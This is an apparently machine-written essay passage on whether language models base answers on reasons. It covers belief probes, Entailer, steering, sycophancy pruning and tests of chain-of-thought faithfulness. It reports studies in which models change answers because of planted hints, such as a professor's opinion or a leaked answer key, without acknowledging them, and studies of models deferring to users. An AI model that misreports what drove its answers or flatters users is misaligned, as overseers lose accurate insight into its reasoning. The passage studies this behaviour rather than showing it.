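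*Accuracy* requires that the probe's readings be mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. To test this for support, researchers would need pairs of statements where it is undisputed whether one supports the other. They would also have to check that the probe had found support itself, not something that usually accompanies it. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect truth with over 80% accuracy, but fell to between 40% and 60% when researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

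A probe for support could go wrong even more easily, because it might respond to pairs in which both statements are true or to pairs about the same topic. So the test would need pairs of true statements on the same topic that have no bearing on each other, such as that a bridge is painted green and that it opened in 1931. It would also need pairs in which R supports a false *p*. For example, a suspect's fingerprints on a safe support the claim that he opened it, even if he didn't.

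Even a good test of this kind would help more with R than with H in the bridge case. Everyone agrees that cracks in a main girder are a bad sign. The weight an uninformed person's expectation deserves is more disputable, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that disputed claims are no use for measuring accuracy.

*Coherence* requires the model's beliefs to fit together, and to stay the same when someone rephrases them. We can say more exactly what this means for support if we adopt a common definition, on which R supports *p* when *p* is more probable given R than it would be otherwise. Suppose that 10% of bridges are unsafe, that 40% of the unsafe ones have a cracked main girder, and that 2% of the safe ones do. Then 5.8% of all bridges have a cracked main girder, and about 69% of those are unsafe:

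0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.69

On these figures, the cracks raise the probability that a bridge is unsafe from 10% to 69%, and lower the probability that it is safe from 90% to 31%. Learning that a bridge is unsafe also raises the probability of a cracked girder from 5.8% to 40%, so the support runs in both directions. A coherent model that accepted the first of these claims would accept the others. It would not have to accept that the cracks together with a newly replaced girder support the same conclusion, because further evidence can cancel support, though it cannot make a true claim false. A test designed for ordinary beliefs would therefore not be enough.

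Researchers could ask a model for these probabilities, but Freedman and Toni cite their own earlier work suggesting that models can't report their confidence in a way that obeys basic laws of probability. Even a model whose confidence always changed as it should might only be disposed to believe *p* given R, and Ye thinks that such a disposition is not a belief that R supports *p*.

*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on bridges would also work for medicine. There is some evidence against this even for ordinary beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the activation pattern that indicates truth seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. However, they regard uniformity as a practical requirement. A model without it could still track what supports what, but piecemeal, in a way that researchers would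 find hard to decode.

Chalmers describes a method that may be promising. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained probes to identify names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes could read off that Greg lives in Italy. A similar method might detect that a model treats cracked girders as evidence that a bridge is unsafe. It would have to detect that relation, because the ideas of cracks, girders and danger might all be active in a model that thought the cracks were harmless.

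*Use* requires the model to tend to draw on the representation when it produces text, as one draws on a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and seeing what changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper.

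For the bridge, researchers would alter the representation that cracks are a sign of danger, but not the representation that this girder is cracked. The model should then still report the cracks but no longer treat them as a problem, and it should still call a bridge unsafe if its deck had collapsed. If the model stopped reporting the cracks, or started calling every bridge safe, the researchers would have altered something else.

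The model can meet this standard without using the belief every time. In variant B, the user's expectation leads the model to its answer, and the model's belief about the cracks makes no difference. It can still count as a belief as long as the model uses it on other occasions. If the model never used it, Herrmann and Levinstein would have no reason to call it a belief, and no one, including Setiya, could appeal to it as a support belief.

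Herrmann and Levinstein found that no method available at the time met their standards, even for ordinary beliefs. They allow that models may have nothing that meets those standards.

### Asking a model whether its premises support its conclusion

A more direct approach is to ask a model whether one statement supports another. Some older systems did this and used the response to choose an answer. In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) trained a model with 11 billion parameters, small by today's standards, to suggest premises for a statement, score how likely a statement was to be true, and score whether a set of premises entailed a conclusion.

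Given a multiple-choice question, their system Entailer turned each option into a statement and went through the following steps:

1. It generated premises that might entail the statement. For "a paperclip is made of metal", it suggested that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal.
2. It scored each premise from 0 to 1. "A paperclip is made of steel" got 0.995.
3. It scored the step from the premises to the conclusion, which in this case got 0.998.
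4. It multiplied all these scores together to get a score for the argument.
5. It looked for arguments for the premises themselves, and kept them if they raised the total.

Entailer then chose the option with the best argument, so its verdict about support could change the answer. If two premises scored 0.9 each and the step scored 0.95, the argument would score about 0.77. With the same premises and a step that scored 0.1, the argument would score about 0.08.

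This way of answering was about as accurate as asking the same model directly whether each option was true. Both methods scored 75.2% on one set of science questions, and on another Entailer scored 75.4% and the direct method 74.1%. Human judges said that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's explanations, compared with 34% for an earlier system. But the model also rated some bad steps as valid. For example, it inferred that cooking food requires a fire because cooking requires heating the food and fire can be used to heat things. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right, and attributed 47% of these errors to faulty reasoning.

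Entailer avoids the Tortoise's regress by scoring the step from premises to conclusion only once. It doesn't then add "these premises entail this conclusion" to the premises and check whether the longer list entails the conclusion. But its verdict concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which is not quite what Leite or Ye had in mind. In its argument that a suit of armour conducts electricity because it is made of metal, for example, "metals conduct electricity" is itself one of the premises. Multiplying the scores doesn't separate triggering from structuring causes either, since it treats the score for the step just like the score for a premise.

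The follow-up, *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), used Entailer's model to build a network of statements around each question, with over 350 on average. The model judged whether each statement was true and how strongly some statements implied others. A separate program then removed contradictions by changing as few of the model's firmer verdicts as it could. The paper measured consistency by how often the model accepted a rule's conclusion when it accepted the rule's premises. The program raised this figure from 87.0% to 96.1% on one set of questions and by similar amounts on two others, while accuracy hardly changed.

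The inconsistencies are the most interesting result for theories of basing. In one example, the model accepted that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two claims together imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. But it denied that heating ice will leave a puddle. So it had the premises and the support belief, at least by the test that Kassner and colleagues used, without drawing the conclusion. People do this too, but it means that a model's agreement that R supports *p* is weak evidence that R led it to *p*.

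Both papers use a very simple definition of belief, under which a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein would want much more than that. Kassner and colleagues also make no claim about how the model reasons internally. Their system relies on verdicts about support because a program outside the model is written to use them.

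They suggested doing the same with models like ChatGPT, by asking "Does p imply h?" and taking the probability of "yes" as the model's confidence. A model that writes a chain of thought can raise the question itself, without an outside program, and write down an answer before it replies to the user.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

To think "the cracks are a good reason for my belief" or "I believe it because of the cracks", a model would need, besides a support belief, some idea of what a belief is and of itself as having one. This requirement matters mainly for Audi's and Leite's theories, which involve self-ascription.

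Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested part of this ability with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about the differences between belief, knowledge and fact. In one kind of question, a user says that they believe something and then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) covers 15 models. The version published in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 and reports that all of them had trouble acknowledging users' false beliefs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

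Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* reports that the newest models in the study were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain this failure. The models seem to have answered a question about the user as if it were a question about the world. They may not grasp what a belief is, or training may only have made them prone to correct mistakes.

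A follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), tried to separate these possibilities. It replaced "believe" with each of 18 verbs and compared instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. Models' performance depended on the wording. This fits the second explanation better, since a model with no grasp of belief should do badly under every wording, unless it was relying on a superficial cue.

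The beliefs in these tests are the user's, not the model's own, which limits what we can learn from them about self-ascription. But the tests are relevant to the bridge example, because H is the fact that the user expects the bridge to be unsafe. To accept or reject H as evidence, a model has to distinguish "the user expects the bridge to be unsafe" from "the bridge is unsafe". If it turned every question about the first into a question about the second, it could hardly have a view on whether the first supports the second. A model that fails Suzgun and colleagues' test loses track of the user's opinion altogether, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models flatter users by giving their opinions too much weight.

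A test that used Moore's paradox would come closer to testing self-ascription. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) is about the paradox in language models. Setiya's version concerns reasons, so researchers could check whether a model ever says, "The bridge is unsafe, and the cracks are evidence of this, but I don't believe it's unsafe even partly because of the cracks." Avoiding such remarks would be a fairly weak sign of self-knowledge, because people hardly ever make them and a model could learn to avoid them just by imitating people.

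### Stored, elicitable and active support beliefs

Philosophers distinguish beliefs that people have even when asleep from those that are on their minds. Chalmers and Goldstein and Levinstein apply the distinction to models in the same way. What a model believes all along would be in its weights, and what it is thinking at a given moment would be in its activations. Systems like Entailer show that a third category is useful, for beliefs that a question can bring out:

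- A support belief is *stored* if the model's weights encode it, whether or not anything is making use of it.
- It is *elicitable* if the model affirms it when someone asks.
- It is *active* if the model represents it while producing the answer, either in its activations or in a chain of thought.

A support belief can be elicitable without being stored. A model might never have connected two things until someone asked about them, and then connect them at once. Harman's student Albert was in that position before anyone asked him to justify his belief that he would fail. A belief may also be stored in a way that only some questions elicit. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It would then advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".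 A model might similarly say that a cracked girder makes a bridge unsafe, but fail to mention girders when asked what makes bridges unsafe.

A support belief can also be active without being stored. If the inspection report included a note that hairline cracks in this type of steel are harmless, the model could use that information in its answer even though its weights encode the opposite.

Asking people about support can give them a support belief they didn't have, which makes it hard to find out what they believed before. With models, researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking a fresh copy with the same weights, which leaves the original conversation untouched. If they include the same report, the copy also has the same evidence. But a yes from the copy shows only that the belief can be elicited. The copy may have formed the belief only when asked, and its answer doesn't show what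 was active when the original model called the bridge unsafe.

It is also hard to distinguish a stored belief from a stored habit. Training could give a model weights that lead from "cracked girder" to "unsafe" without giving it any view about evidence, much as Joe always goes from thinking he is late to thinking he is running. The best sign of a belief would be that the model could use the same information in other ways. It should suggest looking for cracks when asked how to check a bridge, object to an inspection that ignored them, and stop calling the bridge unsafe if the cracks turn out to be only in the paint. A habit of going from one phrase to another wouldn't explain all of this.

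Which kind of support belief a model needs depends on the theory. For Setiya, a stored one is presumably enough, since people have beliefs that they aren't thinking about. This would give models a very large number of reasons, because their weights encode a great deal about what is evidence for what. Whenever a model believed R and *p*, and had a stored belief that R supports *p*, it would believe *p* for the reason R. The same is true of well-read people, but it makes the result in Ezekiel's case look typical. Ye also accepts stored beliefs, but only if they explain why R leads to *p*, and a model's answering yes when asked whether R supports *p* can't show that they do.

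Korcz's reflective route requires both R and the belief that *p* to have helped cause the support belief. This excludes most of what is stored in a model's weights, just as it excluded what the engineer had learned about cracks before she heard of the bridge. The model would have to form a new support belief during the conversation. It might do so by writing in its chain of thought that these cracks are a good reason to think the bridge unsafe. But this would meet the requirement only if the model already believed that the bridge was unsafe and that belief helped cause the remark.

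## Would a belief about support do any work in producing the answer?

On Ye's theory, the model's belief that the inspection report supports its answer has to explain why the report leads it to that answer. Researchers could test whether it does by changing the report and the belief separately and seeing what happens to the answer, but asking the model can't settle it.

### A test with two interventions

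The test needs four versions of the same conversation. The model either learns that the girder is cracked (R) or doesn't, and it either believes that cracks are a sign of danger (the support belief, T) or doesn't. Everything else stays the same, including the user's remark that they expect the bridge to be unsafe (H). Researchers run each version many times and record how often the model answers that the bridge is unsafe (*p*).

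They can then check whether R makes more difference when T is present. The *interaction* between R and T is:

[P(*p* given R and T) − P(*p* given T without R)] − [P(*p* given R without T) − P(*p* with neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of the report on a model that has the support belief, and the second is its effect on a model that lacks it. ("Given" means here that the researchers have brought the condition about, not just that they have observed it.)

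Suppose the model calls the bridge unsafe 90% of the time when it has both R and T, and 30% of the time in each of the other versions. The interaction is (0.9 − 0.3) − (0.3 − 0.3) = 0.6. Ye's theory predicts this pattern when the model's answer is based on R, because R affects the answer only if T is there.

In a second invented case, the probability is 0.9 with both R and T, 0.6 with either one alone, and 0.3 with neither. The interaction is (0.9 − 0.6) − (0.6 − 0.3) = 0. R and T each add 0.3 whether or not the other is present, so they seem to contribute independently. It would be odd for a belief about cracks to make a model more likely to condemn a bridge with no reported cracks, but this could happen if thinking about structural dangers made the word "unsafe" more likely.

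An interaction of zero can come about in other ways too. The table adds two more invented cases.

| Invented case | R and T | T without R | R without T | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R moves the model only with T | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| R and T contribute independently | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| R moves the model and T is idle | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| H moves the model by itself | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

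When T is idle, Korcz would still say that the answer is based on R, but Ye would disagree. The last row is ambiguous because the report might produce the answer even if the user's remark would produce it were the report missing. To find out, researchers would have to delete the remark and run the test again.

The zero for independent contributions also depends on how we measure. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, and 0.6 to odds of 3 to 2, which are 3.5 times as high. If R and T each multiplied the odds by 3.5, the probability with both would be 0.84. It is 0.9, so on this measure they do slightly more together than we would expect from their separate effects. The first case doesn't have this problem, because R does nothing without T.

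A large interaction would show that T affected the answer, but it wouldn't prove that Ye is right. Swapping R and T in the formula gives the same result, so we can't use it to tell which is the triggering cause and which is the structuring cause. The same pattern would also appear if the model used "if the main girder is cracked, the bridge is unsafe" as a second premise, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think people reason this way.

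### Changing the support belief and nothing else

Researchers can easily remove R by deleting the lines about the cracks, but removing T is much harder. The simplest method is to tell the model that this kind of evidence is worthless, for instance by adding a note that cracks of this type are harmless. Philosophers call this *undercutting*, because it attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion. A note that the marks are only scratches in the paint would *undermine* the evidence itself, and a load test that the bridge passed would *rebut* the conclusion. *ArgGYM* (2026), a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems, includes a task in which models must distinguish these three and identify the premise, rule or conclusion under attack.

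Only undercutting targets T, and it may also affect other things. The note might work as general reassurance about the bridge, or the model might defer to whoever wrote it. The four versions help because if the note lowers the probability that the model condemns the bridge by the same amount whether or not the report mentions cracks, that effect cancels out of the interaction.

A second method is to edit the model's weights. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to reduce factual sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs. In each of two small models, they used examples of the model giving way to a user to pick out 1,000 of its billions of weights, and set those weights to zero. The models then gave way less often and did about as well as before on tests of reading, factual knowledge and coding. But they also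 became less likely to accept information from experts, reference works and software tools, even when it would have corrected a mistake. An edit meant to stop a model from treating the user's expectation as evidence might therefore also weaken its response to the inspection report.

Researchers can also *steer* a model by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its activations while it runs. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports steering models towards or away from believing their own answers. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B stopped writing straight after its answer 74% of the time without steering, 99% of the time when steered towards belief, and 0.2% of the time when steered away from it. Changing whether the model stops may be one of the ways such a belief has its effects. But a model that goes on writing has more chances to revise its answer, so if steering T changed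 the verdict on the bridge, the cause could be a change in how long the model kept writing.

More precise interventions are possible in simpler settings. Millière and Buckner describe a model trained on records of Othello moves. When researchers flipped its representation of one square, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board. A belief about evidence is harder to isolate than the state of a square, but Millière and Buckner also describe a method that starts from a model's errors. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether its activations wrongly represent the subject as plural, correct them, and see whether the verb changes. They could do the same with a model that called a bridge safe despite a cracked girder. If its activations represented the cracks as harmless, and correcting this alone made it call the bridge unsafe,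 that would be good evidence that T can help produce the answer.

### How answers respond to evidence

Most existing experiments change the evidence and leave beliefs about support alone. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave models questions with different kinds of evidence and asked how confident they were in their answers. The table shows how GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did on 200 science questions.

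| Evidence supplied | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Relevant and correct | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| From a different question | 86.1% | 70% |
| In conflict with the correct evidence | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| A guess or vague memory that gives the right answer | 90.2% | 88% |

Relevant evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. Evidence from a different question lowered confidence by about 6 percentage points, though it should have made no difference. The guesses are the most interesting result for theories of basing because they raised accuracy by 15 points while the model's stated confidence fell slightly. This is roughly what we would expect if R could move a model to an answer without the model taking R to be good support. But a sensible person might also follow a guess while remaining unsure, and a model's stated confidence is a rough guide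 to what it takes to be good support.

Shapira and colleagues came closer to changing T by itself. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, had answered correctly. They told the models that an independent source had chosen a particular wrong answer, and varied only the source's stated accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). The models switched to the wrong answer more often as this accuracy rose.

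In this experiment, R is the source's choice and T is the model's view of how much that choice is worth. The model never learned the source's accuracy without also learning its answer. But accuracy alone could hardly favour any one option, so the results look like a positive interaction. They still don't show that the models believed anything about support, because training might have given them a habit of following whatever appears next to a high accuracy figure.

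The study also bears on the user's remark about the bridge. The models were more likely to follow a user's unsupported opinion than a stranger's or a friend's, and much more likely still to follow an expert or a textbook. Telling them that only an independent grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference. If the models had agreed with users only to win their approval, they should have agreed less when told the user wouldn't see the answer. This suggests that H may influence a model partly as evidence, though a habit of agreeing with people could also persist when they won't see the answer.

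### When the support for a conclusion is gone

A model whose conclusion depends on a support belief should give up the conclusion when it gives up the belief. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested how nine models revise their conclusions, using invented words so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Each conversation began with general rules and a conclusion to assess, then added new facts one at a time. In one type of problem, the model had to say after each fact whether the conclusion held, and then whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect.

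When GPT-5-mini had accepted the conclusion and the next fact defeated it, the model said in 95.4% of cases that the fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right verdict on the conclusion in only 20.3%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

The models gave their verdict on the conclusion before they said what effect the fact had, so what they said about its effect came too late to influence the verdict. This weakens the apparent evidence that they had a belief about support that played no part in producing the answer. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order, most of the models they retested became much worse at recognizing that a fact weakened the conclusion, and Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. Perhaps these models had no view about how the fact bore on the conclusion until they had given their verdict on it. The facts also included exceptions to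 rules, direct denials and reports from more reliable sources, so not all of them challenged the step from evidence to conclusion.

Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate when a new fact supported a conclusion it already accepted than when the fact defeated it. With a chain of thought, the gap was less than 1 point. A chain of thought lets a model work out how a fact bears on the conclusion before answering, and a support belief could be useful at that stage. But it also lets the model go through all the rules again from the beginning, so the improvement might have nothing to do with support beliefs.

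Conclusions that a model learned in training may survive the loss of their support for a different reason. The model may have stored a finding without any connection to the paper it came from, whereas a person who had based a belief on that paper would have some reason to reconsider on hearing of its retraction. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, that confidently repeated scientific findings despite later corrections or retractions. This is only one example, and the model may never have come across the corrections.

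### A circuit for syllogisms

The experiments so far mainly examine the evidence a model receives and the answers it gives. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked inside GPT-2 Medium, a small early model, while it completed arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C, but some of the model's early layers make B more likely, because B followed "A are" in the first premise. Another component detects that B appears in both premises and suppresses B, and later components carry C to the end of the sentence.

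To test whether this circuit was responsible for the answer with letters, they replaced the activity of its components with average values. The model got worse, so the circuit was necessary. When they did this to all the other attention components instead, the circuit alone matched the whole model's performance, so it was also sufficient.

The results changed when words replaced the letters. The circuit was still sufficient for arguments with true premises. For arguments like "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond", it was still necessary but no longer sufficient. Replacing the subject, "pilots", should not affect what follows from the premises. Such changes had almost no effect with letters, but with words they roughly halved the odds of the right answer over the wrong one on average, although the effect varied widely. Millière and Buckner describe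 this as a general circuit that conflicting knowledge of the world can override. The test with changed subjects supports their description better than the circuit's insufficiency does, because the insufficiency shows only that the model also needs its other parts.

The circuit that Kim, Valentino and Freitas describe gets from the premises to the conclusion by suppressing a repeated term, which is more like a built-in rule than a support belief. Nothing they found in it represents the premises as supporting the conclusion. If larger models draw conclusions about bridges in a similar way, R could lead to *p* without T. But the researchers studied small models and simple arguments, and found that the contributions of individual components became more complicated as models grew.

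### Could training replace the support belief?

On one rival view, models don't need support beliefs because training already fills the role that Ye gives to those beliefs. Training is the structuring cause, since it produced the weights that make a report of cracks lead to the answer "unsafe".

This view fits Owain Evans's description of models in an essay from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Evans suspects that a model answering without a chain of thought usually hasn't weighed the evidence, and that its answer comes from human texts that are relevant to the question and resemble the sources that led to truthful answers in training. Many people can likewise state Fermat's Last Theorem without having gone through the proof. Evans presents these ideas as quick takes, and models have improved a great deal since. The bridge case also differs, because the model learns about the girder from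 the report it is given, and training supplies only the connection between cracks and danger.

This view counts too many things as reasons, because almost anything has a structuring cause. Something made Joe the sort of person who runs when he is late, but his being late is not his reason for believing that he is running. If training had rewarded a model for agreeing with people, it would have set the model up to move from the user's expectation to the answer "unsafe". The view would then make H a reason for which the model believes *p*, even if the model gave H no weight as evidence.

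A better version of the view would count only training that connected R to *p* because R is evidence for *p*. Millière and Buckner discuss theories on which the function of an internal state depends on what a learning process selected it for. Training might have strengthened the connection between cracks and "unsafe" because it led to true answers, and the connection between a user's opinion and agreement because users liked agreement. This would distinguish R from H without giving the model any beliefs about support. But it would mean that two models with the same weights could have different reasons for the same answer, if one had got its weights by accident. It also has the same trouble with the detective's drugged coffee as the view that taking is only a disposition.

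Ye could accept that training is a structuring cause and deny that it *replaces* the belief. An engineer's education also explains why she concludes that a bridge with a cracked girder is unsafe, but it does so by giving her the belief that such cracks are dangerous. Training may have done the same for the model. To find out, researchers could try to remove that belief with a single edit. If the edit stopped the model from calling cracked bridges unsafe, from telling inspectors to look for cracks, and from concluding that repairing a girder makes a bridge safer, then one belief probably produced all three behaviors. If each behavior needed a separate edit, training more likely produced a collection of habits.

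The pruning experiment gives a little evidence against the most piecemeal picture. When Shapira and colleagues selected weights again using only cases in which models followed reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as those they had selected for sycophancy. (Repeating the selection for sycophancy with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%.) So these models seem to have some shared machinery for responding to claims in their context, though that doesn't amount to a belief about what any particular claim supports.

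### Activations as causes and as reasons

Suppose that researchers knew exactly which activations had produced the model's answer. They might still not know what it was based on. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, gives four reasons for thinking that people's beliefs can't be based on brain processing as such:

- Reasons are about things and bear logically on what they support, while the firing of neurons, described physically, does neither.
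- People have access to their reasons, but they can't introspect the chemicals in their brains.
- People can revise their reasons by thinking, but they can't decide how many calcium ions enter a neuron.
- A belief that a brain tumour causes is badly based because its cause isn't one of the person's reasons, and the same is true of a belief caused by ordinary brain processing.

The comparison with the tumour is the weakest of these. A tumour bypasses a person's reasons, but ordinary brain activity may be how those reasons have their effects. Moore allows that people's beliefs can be based on reasons that are realized in brain processes or work through them.

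The same distinction applies to models, whose activations can be described as numbers or by what they represent. The output of an attention component, described as a list of numbers, is not a reason for thinking that a bridge is unsafe. But if some activations represent the girder as cracked, and they lead to the answer because of what they represent, the cracks can be the model's reason. Finding a circuit therefore doesn't rule out that the model has reasons, but to show that it does, we must also say what the activity in the circuit represents.

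Moore considers someone who watches a live scan of their own brain while deliberating, and replies that such access would be too rare to matter. That reply wouldn't work for a model that constantly received readings of its own activations. But the model couldn't learn from the numbers alone that cracks are a sign of danger. If researchers added labels that said so, the model would be learning what the activations represent, and that content is what could be a reason.

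This also affects what researchers can learn by steering. Moore recounts George Pappas's example of a volunteer whose brain is wired to a machine. While the volunteer is working out where a puzzle piece goes, technicians use the machine to make him believe that the piece goes exactly where his reasoning was leading him. If the machine also stops his reasoning from having any effect, he has good reasons for the belief but doesn't hold it because of them. Researchers who steered a model straight to the answer "unsafe" would be doing much the same thing, even if the inspection report was in the context.

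Steering T is different. Suppose researchers made a model believe that cracks are a sign of danger, and because of this belief, the report led it to conclude that the bridge was unsafe. On Ye's definition, the conclusion would be based on the cracks, but it would not be *properly* based on them unless the model also had some justification for that belief.

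## When a model says why it answered, is the report true?

Steering a model or editing its weights takes special access, so most people who want to know why a model gave an answer ask it or read its chain of thought. Both are useful only if what the model writes matches what caused the answer. People make mistakes about their own reasons too, and psychologists have studied those mistakes for much longer.

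### The stockings on the right

Keeling describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed people four identical pairs of stockings and asked which was the best quality. People tended to pick the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by mentioning supposed features of that pair, such as how sheer it was. This is an example of *confabulation*, in which people sincerely give a reason that didn't lead to their choice.

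Comparing many people's choices can show that position had an effect, but not which people it affected. If position made no difference, about 25% would choose the right-hand pair. So if 40% chose it, many of them would probably have chosen it anyway.

The mistake is also harder to identify than it looks. Suppose a shopper believes that the pair on the right is the sheerest, that sheerness is a sign of quality, and that this pair is the best. On Setiya's theory, sheerness is her reason, so her report is true even if only the pair's position caused her belief. Ye would say that her report is false and her belief is based on nothing, since she doesn't think position has any bearing on quality. Ye's verdict seems better.

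But position may instead have made the right-hand pair look sheerer to her, which led her to judge it the best. In that case she is right about her reason but doesn't know what made the pair look sheerer.

Keeling thinks that people have better access to their reasons than such experiments suggest. She argues that if an ordinary adult believes something for a reason, they are in a position to form a justified true belief that it is their reason. A factor they had no way of discovering would only be a reason *why* they believed it, not their reason for believing it. People could still confabulate on this view, because being able to identify the reasons they have doesn't stop them from claiming others.

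Keeling argues that a reason has to make the belief intelligible to the person who holds it. Her character Oscar has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which makes him believe that every table is dirty. One day the table in front of him is covered in crumbs, and he takes them to be a good reason to think that it is dirty. His medication has also started to work, so for once his belief about the crumbs helps sustain his belief about the table. But he doesn't know this, and if someone asked why he thought the table was dirty, he would say it was just because of his OCD.

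Oscar has both a suitable cause and a support belief, but Keeling thinks that something is still missing. If she is right, whether a model can report its reasons bears on whether it has any. Her claim covers only thinkers who have concepts like *belief* and *reason*, so it exempts infants and animals, and perhaps some models. Ye could reply that Oscar's taking the crumbs to be evidence isn't why they sustain his belief. If that were why, it would be more natural to say that the crumbs were his reason and that he was wrong about what his reason was.

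### Planting a hint

When a model says "I think the bridge is unsafe because the main girder is cracked", it reports what it believes and what led it to that belief. It also implies that cracks in a main girder are a sign of danger. Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true. If the user's expectation led the model to its belief, the model's report of what led it there is false, but it may still believe that the bridge is unsafe and that cracks are a sign of danger.

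Most experiments test only a model's stated or implied report of what influenced its answer. In a *faithful report*, the stated reason matches what influenced the answer. To check this, researchers need evidence of the influence that doesn't depend on the model's report. They usually ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it, and they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

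Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this approach to work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They gave models either a supposed expert's opinion or worked examples in which the positions of the answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the cause. The experiment with answer positions resembles the stockings experiment.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

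Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. The proportion of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models. These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1's was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, but Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies judged acknowledgment differently, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

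### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. The looser method counted a chain of thought as acknowledging the hint if it contained a telltale phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believed. If there was no such phrase, three language models voted on whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the stricter method, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged every case on whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The table covers five kinds of hint.

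| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged (looser method) | Acknowledged (stricter method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model itself chose this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
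| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion produced the largest gap, probably because the models usually mentioned the professor but often didn't present the opinion as the deciding reason for their answer. A chain of thought might include the fact that a professor favours B, a plan to check this independently, and then a bad argument for B. It mentions the hint but presents the argument as the reason for the answer.

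The same could happen with the bridge. A model might write that the user expects the bridge to be unsafe, add that expectations aren't evidence, and then cite the cracks. If the user's expectation caused its answer, the report would be unfaithful even though it mentioned the expectation. A test that looked only for a mention would miss this. But the stricter method relies on another model's interpretation. On the professor hints, Young's different classification methods sometimes agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance.

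Some of the missing acknowledgments may not be failures at all. Young compared a single run without the hint and a single run with it, so a model that was wavering might have switched to the hinted answer anyway. The sixth kind of hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers changed to match it. If the same number of answers changed by chance for every kind of hint, chance would account for 29% of the 650 changes in the second row of the table. Leaving those cases out could raise the stricter figure from 35.5% to about 50%. For the stolen answer key, the figure would rise only from 79.4% to about 84%. (Position probably had some effect of its own, in which case chance played a smaller part.)

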